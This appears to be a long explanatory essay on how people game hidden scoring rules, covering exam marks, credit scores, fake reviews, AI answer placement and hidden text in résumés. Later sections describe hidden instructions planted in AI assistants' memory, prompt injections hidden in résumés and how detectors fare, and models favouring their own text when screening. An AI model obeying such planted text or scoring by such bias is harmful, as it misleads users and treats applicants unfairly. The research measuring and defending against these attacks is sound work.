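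The exam shows why that assumption fails. Qualified candidates below 80 all failed when they trusted last year's mark of 75, and a much smaller error does as much damage. If they believe the mark is 79, everyone with a true score from 70 to 80 still stops short and fails, so the loss is 10% of all candidates. Overestimating the mark does far less damage. If candidates believe it is 81, only those between 70 and 71 give up, and the loss is 1%. If candidates believed the mark was 79 but aimed two points above it, the loss would also be 1%, so it depends heavily on how much margin people leave.

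In this model, hiding the rule can change a person's result only from a pass to a fail. That helps the operator when the pass would have been a mistake and hurts it otherwise. Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding the rule must increase the operator's errors if the share of people whose result changes is more than twice the error rate of the published rule. Hiding the rule can also reduce errors. If the exam's operator left its mark at 70 but hid it, and candidates guessed 69, the unqualified people who would have passed under a published mark would stop at 69 and fail, and the operator would make no mistakes. Raising the mark and hiding it work against each other, because a higher mark works only if qualified people know what score they need. An operator that has raised its mark should therefore publish it, while one that relies on secrecy should leave the mark where it was and expect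 the benefit to end when candidates have pooled enough results to find it.

The paper tests this on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American site where people lend to one another. The researchers kept six features that borrowers can influence, such as available credit and the number of credit inquiries. They trained the gaming-resistant method from *Strategic Classification* to predict whether Prosper had rated a loan B or better, then simulated borrowers who each learned the rule from a sample of other people's results. When borrowers knew the rule exactly, the method was about 84% accurate, roughly the same as an ordinary classifier that nobody games. When borrowers had only a few results, accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points, and the method refused roughly half of the creditworthy borrowers it would have approved if the rule had been public. With 4,096 results each, the loss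 was still about 4 points.

In a simpler test with artificial data and one feature, the price of opacity began near 0.5 and levelled off near 0.3, even though people's estimates had become almost exact by then. An appendix to *Strategic Classification in the Dark* describes another artificial population for which the price stayed negative however much people learned. The loan figures combine real records with simulated behaviour and use Prosper's own ratings in place of actual repayment, so they are better evidence that small misunderstandings can do large damage than that any particular lender would lose 4 points.

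### When each circle learns a different part

The simulated borrowers with large samples drew on results from the whole population, but real people mostly hear from friends, classmates and colleagues, who tend to resemble them. Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2022), in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, study what happens when each social circle learns a hidden linear rule from its own members' results. They prove that a circle recovers exactly the part of the rule along which its members vary. For example, if a school trains every pupil to write 300-word essays, its pupils can't learn how length affects marks by comparing results, but pupils at a school where lengths vary can. People in the model are cautious, so they put no effort into anything whose value they cannot see.

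Bechavod and colleagues are mainly interested in effort that makes people better, so in their setting ignorance of the rule is a loss. In one of their examples, three features contribute to true quality with weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. One circle knows the weights of the first and third features, and the other knows those of the second and third. If the operator scores people by the true weights, each circle improves by 5/9, or about 0.56. Giving all three features equal weight raises the improvement to 0.58, because it shifts effort towards the feature that both circles understand. But each circle would improve by 1 if the operator told both the true weights, so adjusting the hidden rule recovers very little of the improvement lost by hiding it.

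They also ran the model on credit records from Taiwan and on American census data, dividing people into circles by age, education, marital status or country. In the census data, the gap in improvement between people from Western countries and everyone else was more than four times the gap between younger and older people. In the Taiwanese data, age made a large difference and education almost none. The researchers based these divisions on common ideas about who mixes with whom and did not observe how anyone actually responded, so the results show that such gaps can be large, but not where they exist.

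When people can game a score, the same mathematics predicts who will get the points. Members of a well-connected group learn more of the rule, so they gain more from both tricks and honest effort. Ghalme and colleagues traced individual borrowers through Prosper's old social network and found one who would have got a loan if she had left her details alone. Nearly all of her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details and was refused too. An operator worried about this kind of unfairness has a reason to publish whatever the best-connected candidates already know. Publishing is safest for features that people can raise only by getting better at what the score is meant to measure.

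### Revealing part of the rule

Operators can also publish partial information about their rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models candidates who start with beliefs about which rule the operator might be using. The operator may rule out some possibilities but may not lie. In one of the paper's examples, converted here to a 100-point exam, gaming is so easy that no published pass mark can stop it. Only people at 95 or above are qualified, but anyone can add up to 50 points. Even if the operator sets the mark at 100, everyone who starts at 50 or above can reach it, and 45% of all candidates pass without being qualified.

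Suppose, though, that candidates think there is a 90% chance that the mark is 90 and a 10% chance that it is 100, and the operator truthfully tells them it is one of the two. Going from 90 to 100 would cost a fifth of the value of a pass but raise the chance of passing only from 90% to 100%, so unqualified candidates stop at 90. A candidate already above 95 has less than half as far to go, finds the last few points worth the cost, and passes. Accuracy rises from 55% to 100%.

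The trick works only if candidates misjudge the odds and don't share their results. If one person posted that they had failed with 92, the others would know that the mark is 100, and accuracy would fall back to 55%. Cohen and colleagues also prove that finding the best statement to release is NP-hard when beliefs can take any form, though they solve the problem for candidates who consider every mark in a range equally likely. Their everyday examples of partial disclosure look more durable than the exam. A technology firm might tell applicants that the interview will cover lists and binary trees, and a lender might say which factors it ignores. Neither statement relies on a false belief, and the firm's statement encourages applicants to study something the job may require.

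Cofone and Strandburg (2026) reach a similar position on legal grounds in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, warning that operators can cite gaming to conceal a scorer that is biased or simply poor. They want regulators to ask what kind of information is at stake and who would receive it. On this view, the risk of gaming might justify withholding the exact weights from candidates, but it would not justify withholding error rates from the public. Candidates can't use error rates, or the way errors fall on different groups, to work out how to raise a score, so an operator can disclose them with little risk. If the rates look suspicious, the operator should have to explain them and disclose more.

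### How fast a trick spreads

Once somebody finds a trick, the operator needs to know how soon most candidates will hear of it. A simple model uses the odds that a candidate knows the trick, which are p ÷ (1 − p) when a share p of candidates know it. If everyone who knows the trick keeps telling people at a steady rate, including some who have already heard it, the odds grow by a constant factor each week. If the odds double each week, going from 1% awareness (odds of 1 to 99) to 50% (even odds) takes log₂ 99 weeks, or about 6.6.

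| Week | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who know the trick | 1% | 4% | 14% | 39% | 72% | 91% |

For the first month, the trick looks like a minor problem. Suppose the operator notices it after about two and a half weeks, when 5% of candidates know it. If changing the scorer then takes two weeks, 17% will know the trick when the new version goes live. If it takes four weeks, 46% will know, and if it takes eight, 93% will. An operator can delete an item from a keyword list in a day, but changing a trained scorer may require newly marked answers and new checks against human raters. Old results can also stay in use after the fix. pymetrics reused applicants' game results for 330 days, so a score inflated just before a fix could have counted for most of a year.

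The weekly doubling is an assumption, and an operator should replace it with a rate measured from its own counts. The model also assumes that everybody mixes with everybody. Where people learn from separate circles, a trick may reach everyone at one school before anyone at the next has heard of it, and a low overall average will hide this. A popular post or video can also skip the slow early weeks. If it raises awareness from 1% to 10% in a day, it does what would take three and a half weeks by word of mouth.

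In *Managing visibility on YouTube through algorithmic gossip* (2019), an ethnographic study of beauty vloggers, Sophie Bishop named one such channel "algorithmic gossip". The term covers the theories and strategies about a recommendation algorithm that creators develop together and share in order to stay visible and earn a steady income. The evidence about job seekers is more anecdotal. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) cites accounts of people who take classes on getting past an AI hiring filter, or edit their applications to "beat the bots". Forums are probably better than short videos for pooling results, because they can collect them from both successful and rejected applicants, which pooling requires. A short video spreads one person's method to a large audience quickly, but its viewers seldom learn how many people tried the method and failed.

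Frequent updates can backfire as a defence if the operator hides them. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) consider people who cannot see the current rule and respond to an average of past ones, much as university applicants go by earlier years' cut-offs. Each past rule counts γ times as much as the one that replaced it, where γ is between 0 and 1. An operator that hides its rules can make up to 1 ÷ (1 − γ) times as many mistakes as one that announces them all, which is ten times as many when γ is 0.9. Mistakes can also multiply with the number of different kinds of people who can make themselves look the same. These are worst cases for operators that don't randomise, so they don't predict the effect of a typical update. They do suggest announcing any change that makes old advice harmful to qualified people, who will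 otherwise keep following it.

### Beliefs about what an AI wants

Groups can also agree on something false. Goergen and colleagues ran twelve studies with 13,342 participants and found that people describe themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they think an AI will assess them. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would observe how they approached a task. They were told whether the assessor was an AI or a person, but not which qualities counted. On a seven-point scale, the average rating for an analytical approach was 6.00 with the AI and 5.59 with the person, and for an intuitive approach it was 4.20 with the AI and 4.82 with the person. Participants thought the AI would give far more weight to analytical qualities than the person would (5.79 against 4.19), and statistically this belief accounted for much of the difference in how they described themselves.

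The effect was similar in a sample chosen to resemble the American population, where how much people knew about AI made no significant difference. It was stronger among younger people. It was smaller in a trial with freelancers who applied for one of two otherwise identical jobs on Upwork. Those who expected an AI to read their application rated themselves 4.41 for being analytical, compared with 4.02 for those who expected a human. The researchers could not guarantee that applicants were randomly assigned to the two jobs, so the controlled studies are better evidence of cause.

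People in these studies formed the same theory of what machines reward without needing a forum, and acted on it without any results to check it against. The theory may well be wrong. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) tested what language models reward when they screen résumés, by varying only what applicants said about AI. Most consistently, the models favoured applicants who mentioned AI, even for jobs that had little to do with it, and marked down those who were sceptical of it. These effects were modest compared with those of real differences in qualifications. An applicant who hides their intuition to suit an AI evaluator may therefore gain nothing, while someone who mentions honest doubts about AI loses points without knowing why.

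Applicants who share a mistaken belief about what an AI rewards can still make its scores less useful. If an employer wants intuitive people for some posts and all the applicants describe themselves as analytical, the employer can no longer find the intuitive ones, even though nobody has gained. Laws in the European Union, Illinois and New York City require employers to disclose that they use AI in hiring. Employers who disclose only that, and not what the AI looks for, recreate the conditions of these experiments. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior* (Goergen et al., 2025) advises companies to practise "radical transparency" about what the AI evaluates, and to check regularly whether applicants are becoming more alike.

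### The chatbot as a shared coach

Word of mouth takes weeks to reach half a group, but a popular chatbot can give millions of people much the same advice on the same day. People can also use a trick they got from a chatbot without knowing it. The clearest case is self-preference, a model's bias towards its own text, which Xu and colleagues measured in résumé screening.

The researchers replaced only the summary at the top of each résumé and showed the judge nothing else, so the facts about the candidate stayed the same. After controls for writing quality, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a self-preference of 82%, the gap between its chances of choosing its own version and the human one, so it chose its own about 91 times in 100. It did so even when human readers thought the human version was better. In the simulated hiring rounds, five human-written résumés and five that the judge had rewritten competed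 for four interviews, so the advantage of using the judge's model was purely relative. If all ten applicants had used it, still only four would have got interviews.

Matching the employer's model is much less reliable when other applicants use chatbots too. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own text to that of two other models by 12 and 15.5 percentage points after controls, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's text to its own. Xu and colleagues also tested two ways to reduce the preference for AI text over human text. Telling the judge to ignore who wrote the résumé cut Llama 3.3's self-preference from 79% to 30%, but GPT-4o's only from 82% to 61%. Having the judge vote alongside two small models with little self-preference cut the figure to between 23% and 30% for all three judges tested. Small models may be worse at judging quality, so an employer should check such a panel's accuracy as well as its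 bias.

A larger follow-up, *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models, independent of candidate quality* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), assumes that every applicant uses AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for ten jobs with 50 candidates each, and nine of those models scored the letters in 414,000 evaluations. The evaluators largely agreed on which models wrote the best letters. Two small models that run on an applicant's own laptop came last, which puts people who cannot pay for a better one at a disadvantage. Beyond this shared ranking, evaluators also favored letters they had written themselves. This self-preference was strongest in DeepSeek V4 Flash and practically absent in Claude Haiku 4.5.

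When the evaluators were given the CV as well as the letter, the highest-scoring model's lead over the average shrank by almost three quarters. In the worst pairing, the stronger half of the candidates used one of the laptop models and the weaker half used DeepSeek V3.2. That choice of model alone pushed about 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top half. Random variation in the scores already displaced about two. The researchers chose which CV went with which job, so real applicants, who choose jobs that suit them, might fare differently.

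Pagan and colleagues traced the ranking to ordinary features of the writing. Evaluators gave most credit to letters that closely resembled the job advertisement, and also rewarded readable prose. A chatbot that echoes the advertisement therefore does for every user what a forum would eventually have taught them to do. But employers can then learn little about applicants from their letters. Pagan and colleagues cite Galdin and Silbert's study of Freelancer.com, which found that widespread use of AI made written applications much less informative and led clients to hire high-ability workers 19% less often.

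These results are relevant to what an employer should disclose. If an employer publishes the criteria for a job, applicants can present relevant evidence whichever chatbot they use. The name of the screening model mainly helps them choose a chatbot, and the best choice may change. GPT-4o-mini's letters ranked second when the evaluators were given only the letter, but fell below average when they were also given the CV, and Pagan and colleagues expect the whole ranking to shift as companies update their models. Auditors do need the model's name so they can repeat the test after each update.

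## Estimating what a trick is worth and who will sell it

Chatbot advice is free, but many coaches charge for theirs. Merchants pay for reviews, borrowers pay for a better credit history, and companies pay to have chatbots recommend them. An operator who can estimate what a trick is worth to its users can predict whether people who know it will sell it or keep it to themselves.

Tricks are hard to sell. They are so easy to copy that every buyer can become a rival seller. Buyers also can't judge a trick without seeing it, and once they have seen it they have no reason to pay, a problem economists call Arrow's information paradox. And an update to the scorer can make a trick worthless overnight.

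### The value of a trick to one user

The value of a trick to one person is the gain in their chance of success, times the prize, added up over the time the trick is likely to last:

V = n × Δ × B × (1 + s + s² + … + sᵀ⁻¹) − c.

Here n is the number of attempts a month, Δ is how much the trick raises the chance of success on each attempt, and B is the value of a success. T is the number of months the person keeps trying, and s is the chance that a trick that works this month will still work next month. The cost c includes the price, the time spent and the expected penalty for being caught.

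Suppose a job-seeker sends 20 applications a month for four months, and a trick raises each application's chance of an interview from 10% to 13%. If she values an interview at $200, the trick is worth 20 × 0.03 × $200, or $120, in the first month. If s is 0.8, the trick is worth $354 over the four months, before costs. If the operator updates its software so often that s falls to 0.2, it is worth $150. More frequent updates can't reduce the value below $120 unless one arrives before she first uses the trick.

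For an exam that a candidate takes once, T is 1 and the value is Δ × B. If a pass leads to a visa worth $20,000 to the candidate, a trick that adds ten percentage points to the chance of passing is worth $2,000, even if it stops working the next day. High-stakes tests can therefore support a market for short-lived tricks.

### Fixed marks and fixed places

Whether Δ shrinks as other people learn the trick depends on the kind of prize. Suppose 1,000 applicants have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an effortless trick adds 5 points. If the pass mark is fixed at 90, an applicant picked at random has a 10% chance of passing without the trick and a 15% chance with it, however many others use it.

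Suppose the operator instead gives 100 places to the highest scorers. The cut-off is 90 when nobody uses the trick, and rises to 90 + 5p when a share p of applicants use it.

| Share using the trick | Fixed mark: users | Fixed mark: others | 100 places: users | 100 places: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 15% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| 25% | 15% | 10% | 13.75% | 8.75% |
| 50% | 15% | 10% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
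| Everyone | 15% | – | 10% | – |

Once everyone has the trick, each applicant's chance is back to the original 10%. But at every stage, applicants who use it are five points ahead of those who don't, so the last applicant to hear of it should pay as much as the first. If a place is worth $10,000, each applicant would pay up to $500, and together they could spend half a million dollars without improving their chances.

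### Who shares, who sells and who keeps quiet

When the mark is fixed, sharing a trick costs the sharer nothing as long as the operator doesn't respond. With 100 places, each extra user raises the cut-off by 0.005 points, which costs every other applicant, including the sharer, about 50 cents, so telling one friend costs little. Posting the trick where all 999 rivals will read it costs the sharer about $500, its full value. When ten people compete for one place, each extra user costs the sharer roughly $50, so even friends have a reason not to tell each other.

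Selling pays if

revenue from sales > V if kept secret − V once sold.

An applicant who sells the trick to 50 of the 1,000 applicants at $20 each earns $1,000, but the value of their own chance of a place falls by about $25. The other 949 applicants also lose about $25 each, nearly $24,000 in all. Candidates who have already passed and coaches who never sit the test lose nothing by sharing the trick, so they may do it just for thanks.

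People who use a trick every day have the most reason to keep it secret. Say a merchant makes $5,000 a month from one. If the merchant keeps it secret and it has a 90% chance of surviving each month, it will last ten months on average and bring in $50,000. If selling it cuts that chance to 50%, it will last two months on average and bring in $10,000, so the merchant should sell only for more than $40,000. So the tricks for sale will tend to be ones whose owners have little left to gain from using them.

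Sharing can also attract the operator's attention. Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, extend the standard model to include this kind of harm. Each person's payoff is

gain from the score − own cost of changing it − harm from what others do.

In one version, the harm is the risk of an audit. A university may overlook a few applicants who falsely claim to be top of their class, but will investigate if many do. The harm one applicant suffers because of another is proportional to the square of the first's inflation times the square of the second's, so honest applicants suffer none. Suppose that inflating a feature by a, on a scale from 0 to 1, raises the payoff by a and lowers it by a². Someone who games alone chooses 0.50 and gets a payoff of 0.25. If everyone games and the harm has a weight of 0.8, each person chooses about 0.43 and gets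 0.22. Sharing a trick therefore lowers the sharer's own payoff, even under a fixed mark.

Another version covers congestion, where harm grows as people's submissions become more alike. If many immigrants pledge to settle in thinly populated areas to improve their applications, rents there also rise for those who sincerely plan to live there.

Hossain and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium if harm is symmetric within each pair of people and if costs and harms together rise steeply enough as people game more. An operator can then compute the outcome and train a scorer for it. A fixed number of places breaks the symmetry condition, because a coached applicant can displace an honest applicant who does the coached one no harm. The model also assumes that the operator knows the costs and harms, and the experiments use artificial data. The model leaves out coalitions, so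 it can't be used to predict who will share tricks with whom.

### Fake reviews on Amazon

Every merchant knows that good reviews help, so nobody can charge for that knowledge. Merchants lack people to write the reviews, so they recruit them in large private Facebook groups. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) uses hand-collected data on these groups to identify about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting, and tracks the products' ratings, reviews, sales rank, advertising and prices on Amazon.

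The reviewer buys the product and posts a five-star review, and the merchant then refunds the purchase. About 15% of the products also came with a commission, averaging roughly $6, so the merchant's main cost is giving away the product. Suppose an item sells for $30, costs $10 to make, and Amazon keeps $4.50 of each sale. A refunded sale costs the merchant $14.50 and a genuine one earns $15.50, so a fake review pays for itself if it brings in one extra customer.

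The threshold was so low that it is unsurprising merchants bought reviews for many kinds of product, including some that already had many reviews and high ratings. In an overview of the work, *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio report that average ratings and the number of reviews rose significantly after merchants bought reviews, but only for a short time. Amazon deleted many of the reviews, but only after more than 100 days on average, which left merchants time to profit.

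A rise in sales after a merchant buys reviews doesn't prove that the reviews caused it, because the merchant may have started advertising in the same week. To separate the two effects, the researchers used a brief period when Amazon removed reviews far more aggressively than usual, so some merchants paid for reviews but got little benefit from them. The comparison showed that manipulated ratings had a large causal effect on sales.

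The study also tested whether merchants bought reviews to get good new products noticed. When merchants stopped buying reviews, their products' ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. This suggests that most merchants who bought reviews were selling poor products, and that the trick harmed customers as well as rival merchants.

### Rented credit histories

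American credit-card holders can add an "authorized user", who may spend on the account without being liable for the debt. The account's whole history then appears on that person's credit record, including the years before they joined. From 2007, companies charged people to join strangers' accounts and gave the account holders part of the fee. The buyers got the history but no card or account number. The practice is known as piggybacking.

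In *Credit Where None is Due?*, Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) estimated what a customer could gain. The three Federal Reserve economists built a scoring model that imitates commercial ones and ranks people from 0 to 100. They then added an excellent account to each of 232,467 real credit records. The account dated from 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, almost no balance and no missed payments.

In simulations of renting a very good account, credit scores rose by 6.9 points on average, and by 22.4 points for people whose oldest account was less than two years old. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers, the riskiest group, moved up to the next category. That share was about half among people with at most two accounts of their own, but only 7.9% among those with two or more recent missed payments. Renting an account can therefore make up for having few accounts, but it does little to offset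 recent missed payments. Because the simulated account was very good, typical customers probably gained less.

Piggybacking is still worth something after people learn how it works, because they need an account to join as an authorized user. Old, spotless accounts are scarce, so their holders can keep charging for access. But the trick depends on credit scorers counting those accounts in full. Fair Isaac revised its FICO score to give authorized-user accounts less weight, and VantageScore left them out altogether.

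Neither company could simply exclude the strangers. A federal rule requires lenders to consider accounts that applicants share with a spouse, and credit records generally didn't show which authorized users were spouses. Over a third of the people in the sample had at least one account as an authorized user, nearly all of them presumably for ordinary reasons. When Avery and colleagues rebuilt their model without these accounts, lenders lost little, because the model's score on a standard measure of how well it separates good borrowers from bad fell only from 57.1 to 57.0. Most of the harm fell on honest people with short records. The credit scores of authorized users with at most two accounts of their own dropped by about 5 points on average.

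### Places in AI answers

In the newest of these markets, companies pay to make chatbots and shopping assistants more likely to name them. The trade calls this generative engine optimization, or GEO. In China, reporters for the National Business Daily interviewed nine leading sellers. 宋 and 王 (2026), in *生成式引擎优化（GEO）是什么？*, write that a place in an answer may have cost a supplier 2,000 yuan, or a little under $300. Disreputable sellers flood small websites and personal accounts with articles that cost tens of yuan each, some of which cite invented experts and rankings. When a reporter asked one seller how it could guarantee first place, it mentioned the large companies it was in touch with.

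Some of the tools are free, including ready-made software that Microsoft (2026) linked to companies' attempts to plant a lasting preference for themselves in the memory of people's AI assistants. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different attempts by 31 companies, all of them real businesses, in fields that included health and finance. The companies hid the instructions behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page. How well the method worked varied between assistants and over time, and some of the behaviour that people had reported earlier no longer occurred when Microsoft tested for it.

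Most standard advice on writing for AI systems does little. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) rewrote product descriptions and web pages according to common tips, such as adding statistics or sounding more authoritative, and checked whether a language model then cited them earlier. With GPT-4o-mini, only 3 of 54 combinations of tip and subject area brought a significant gain. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, none did, and every tip made retail products do worse. The best tip moved a retail product up 0.36 places on average, while putting the product first in the list that the model reads moved it up 2.77. Traditional search optimization, which tries to raise a page's position in that list, was therefore worth far more than these tips.

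Puerto and colleagues also varied how many of the competing documents used the same method. The average gain shrank as more documents used it and approached zero when all of them did, as expected from the table for 100 places.

A more systematic search can find something that works. *E-GEO* (2025) used 13,746 shopping queries matched with Amazon listings and tested fifteen common tips on five AI systems. An automated optimizer beat every tip by a wide margin, and the rewriting strategy it found worked across products, queries and systems. Someone who ran such a search would have a trick worth selling, at least until competitors ran it too and found the same strategy. The paper also describes a simple defence, a short clause in the assistant's instructions telling it to flag questionable content. With that clause in place, blatant manipulation counted against a listing, and the optimizer moved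 towards honest prose.

These experiments give the model the page to read, but a real company first has to get its page found. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found no technique with a stable effect, over time and across platforms, on whether AI systems find a page or on what customers then do. Marketers often promise gains of "up to 40%", but the original experiment behind that figure didn't measure clicks or sales. It gave the model five pages and measured one page's share of the answer, weighted by position, which rose from 19.3% to 27.2%.

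Regulators have mainly acted against sellers' claims. China's state broadcaster exposed the trade on its annual consumer-rights programme in March 2026, and regulators and industry experts then warned that poisoned data could become a serious risk to consumers, according to GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China*. *虚假宣传GEO服务，自己制作牌匾送自己，百付科技被市监部门罚款5万元* (杨, 2026) reports that a Beijing district regulator fined a seller called Baifu 50,000 yuan in June. Baifu had published a made-up AI search result that ranked it first, with a 49% market share and a 99% renewal rate. It had adapted the figures from competitors' advertising and placed them on several websites to raise its position in AI answers. It had also paid 2,400 yuan for the six plaques on its office wall that honoured it as an industry leader. Baifu said the case concerned only its own publicity and had harmed no client.

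In October the Shenzhen regulator fined a small seller the same amount for mass-producing false rankings, according to IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026). China also has voluntary standards for the trade, which cover metrics, contracts, pricing and manipulation (Pentzek, *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*, 2026). Google extended its spam policies to AI-generated answers. eWeek's *Google's AI Search Crackdown Puts Australian Businesses and Regulators on Notice* (2026) attributes the change to a BBC investigation that showed how easily planted web pages could feed Google's AI false information.

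The Chinese fines do not show that the sellers' methods worked. Competition-law scholars 陈 and 朱 (2026) explain in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that a regulator can punish an invented ranking without proving that any AI repeated it or that any customer believed it. Proving that a seller disrupted an AI system is harder, because one answer is not enough. Investigators would need repeated tests over time and records of what the seller published and when.

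### Why useless advice keeps selling

Buyers have the same difficulty and fewer resources. The job-seeker whose trick raises her chance of an interview from 10% to 13% would need to send about 1,800 applications with it and 1,800 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That would take 15 years at 20 applications a month, and it would be at least as hard for her to find out that a trick did nothing.

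Luck also produces convincing success stories. If 30% of candidates would pass a test without help, about 300 of a worthless course's 1,000 customers will pass. Some will sincerely recommend the course, while those who failed are more likely to blame themselves or say nothing. People also tend to seek help after an unusually bad result, and their next result would probably be better even without it.

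AI answers change so much from day to day that a placement seller can profit from chance alone. Martinez cites a 45-day study of four AI search engines in which answers to the same question on different days shared only about 34% to 42% of their sources. Suppose a company already appears in 40% of answers to some question. A seller who does nothing to improve that rate, but asks the question five times and sends the company the best result, has a 92% chance of getting at least one answer that names the company.

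Even an effective method gives buyers confusing results. Puerto and colleagues' best tip left 61.0% of retail products where they were, raised 26.2% and lowered 12.8%. About one buyer in eight would conclude that it did harm, and most would see no change.

When buyers can't tell good advice from bad, sellers of bad advice can drive out sellers of good advice. If only one course in four works, the job-seeker should pay at most a quarter of $354, or about $88, for any of them. A seller who spends thousands of dollars on testing then gets the same $88 as one who makes a course up. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in the market for used cars, where buyers who can't recognise a bad car won't pay full price for a good one.

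### What prices, guarantees and advertising reveal

An operator can usually see what sellers charge, what they promise and how much they advertise. A price shows what buyers believe a trick is worth. The 2,000 yuan price of a place in an AI answer suggests that some companies expect at least that much extra profit, but it doesn't show that they get it. A price may fall because the operator fixed the weakness, or because somebody posted the trick on a forum for free, in which case more people are using it than before. To find out whether the trick still works, the operator can buy the advice and score the same submissions with and without it, using its own scorer. This measures Δ directly, which no buyer can do.

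A money-back guarantee is little evidence that a course works. If the worthless course costs $100 and the seller refunds everyone who fails, the seller still keeps $30,000 from the 300 customers who would have passed anyway. If the seller instead paid each failed customer $200, the seller would lose $40,000, and would need half of the customers to pass to break even. A guarantee that pays out more than the price is therefore some evidence of a high pass rate, but the seller may have achieved that rate by accepting only strong candidates. Guarantees of first place in AI answers have a similar weakness, because the seller can choose a question for which the client has few rivals.

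Advertising shows how hard sellers are trying, not how many customers they have. Baifu displayed 20 success stories, but the regulator found that it had provided the service to only 27 companies and could not prove the results it claimed for them. Sellers can also use their methods to promote themselves. The Medill Spiegel Research Center describes one company with about 70 web pages designed to persuade AI platforms that it is the best in various industries. If a chatbot then recommends that company, the method may work, but the recommendation is no evidence of how well the method would work for a client with stronger competitors.

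Advertisements are much more informative when the trick needs the help of strangers. Merchants who recruit reviewers have to tell them which product to buy, so He and colleagues could trace each post to an Amazon listing and track its rating. An advertisement for a course names only the seller. A merchant who can use a profitable trick without help has no reason to advertise.

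## Measuring how many people use a trick

Sellers' advertisements reveal little about how many people use a trick, so an operator has to look for it in the submissions themselves. Any such count will include some innocent submissions and miss some gamed ones. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags. An operator who knows both can correct the raw count:

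real cases = flagged cases × precision ÷ recall.

Checking a sample of flagged cases by hand gives a good estimate of precision. Recall is much harder to estimate, because it depends on how many cases nobody has found.

Hidden text in résumés is the best example so far. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a company that sells recruiting software. The study came from the research collaboration that Duke University announced. hireEZ's chief executive is a co-author, and another co-author was its chief AI scientist when the company collected the data.

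### The résumés and the detectors

One set of 83,277 résumés came from Applicant Match, a hireEZ product that matches applicants to jobs. It contains about 5,000 résumés for each month from July 2024 to November 2025. hireEZ knows how many résumés the product handled each month, so the researchers could estimate totals from the rates in the sample. The other set, of 113,405 résumés, came from several companies' applicant tracking systems and dates from July 2019 to December 2025. The researchers didn't know how many résumés those systems held, so they could estimate only rates from this set.

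The study's two detectors look for text that a screening program can extract from a PDF but a person reading the page can't see.

The rule-based detector (the Hybrid Cascade Detector) first applies four visual rules, which flag tiny type, text that nearly matches its background, and passages that leave almost no contrast or ink on the page. About 2% of résumés trigger at least one rule. A language model then reads only the flagged passages and classifies each as an attempt to influence screening or an accident of design.

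The image-based detector (the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer) gives a model pictures of the pages and all the extracted text. The model looks for words that are in the text but not visible in the pictures, and judges whether someone hid them on purpose. This takes about 25 seconds and costs 1.3 cents per résumé, compared with 1.35 seconds and a hundredth of a cent for the rule-based detector. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the rule-based detector for the full count, which cost about $20 in total.

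### What applicants hid

The rule-based detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. The rate was 1.19% in the Applicant Match set and 0.91% in the tracking-system set. The study calls all of these prompt injections, but the hidden text was ordinary professional content in 90.5% of the flagged Applicant Match résumés and 95.7% of the flagged tracking-system résumés. Most often it was a list of skills, but some applicants hid invented experience, credentials, or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Only about 140 résumés, roughly one in 1,400 of the total, contained a hidden command to an AI. For an operator worried about such commands, that figure is a better starting point than the 1%.

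Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before employers commonly used language models to screen résumés. Zhang and colleagues suggest that keywords remain popular because they work on more kinds of software than hidden commands do. When software sorts a résumé into fields, it can keep a hidden skill but may lose a hidden command. Commands made up a larger share of the flagged résumés in the more recent set. This could mean that they are becoming more common, but it could also reflect the different sources of the two sets.

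The researchers also tried three general-purpose detectors of prompt injection on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had hidden text.

| Detector | Résumés flagged | Real cases among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 12 | 7 | 58.3% | 7% |
| PromptGuard | 11 | 5 | 45.5% | 5% |
| DataSentinel | over 9,000 | 87 | 0.9% | 87% |

PromptArmor and PromptGuard missed nearly everything because their developers designed them to find commands. A hidden list of programming languages reads exactly like a visible one, so a detector that processes only the text can't tell them apart. DataSentinel flagged almost every résumé, and its precision was slightly below the 1% that flagging all of them would give. The comparison favours the study's own two detectors because both had already flagged all 100 real cases, so it couldn't show whether a general-purpose detector finds cases that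 those two miss.

### Correcting the count

To estimate precision, Zhang and colleagues ran both their detectors on the Applicant Match set. Both produced a result for 62,029 résumés. Most of the failures were unusually long résumés that the image-based detector took too long to process. The researchers then checked samples by hand and counted a flagged case as real if the text was in the file, was hard or impossible to see, and looked like a deliberate attempt to influence screening.

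| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked | Real | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 | 517 |
| Rule-based detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 | 166 |
| Image-based detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 | unknown |

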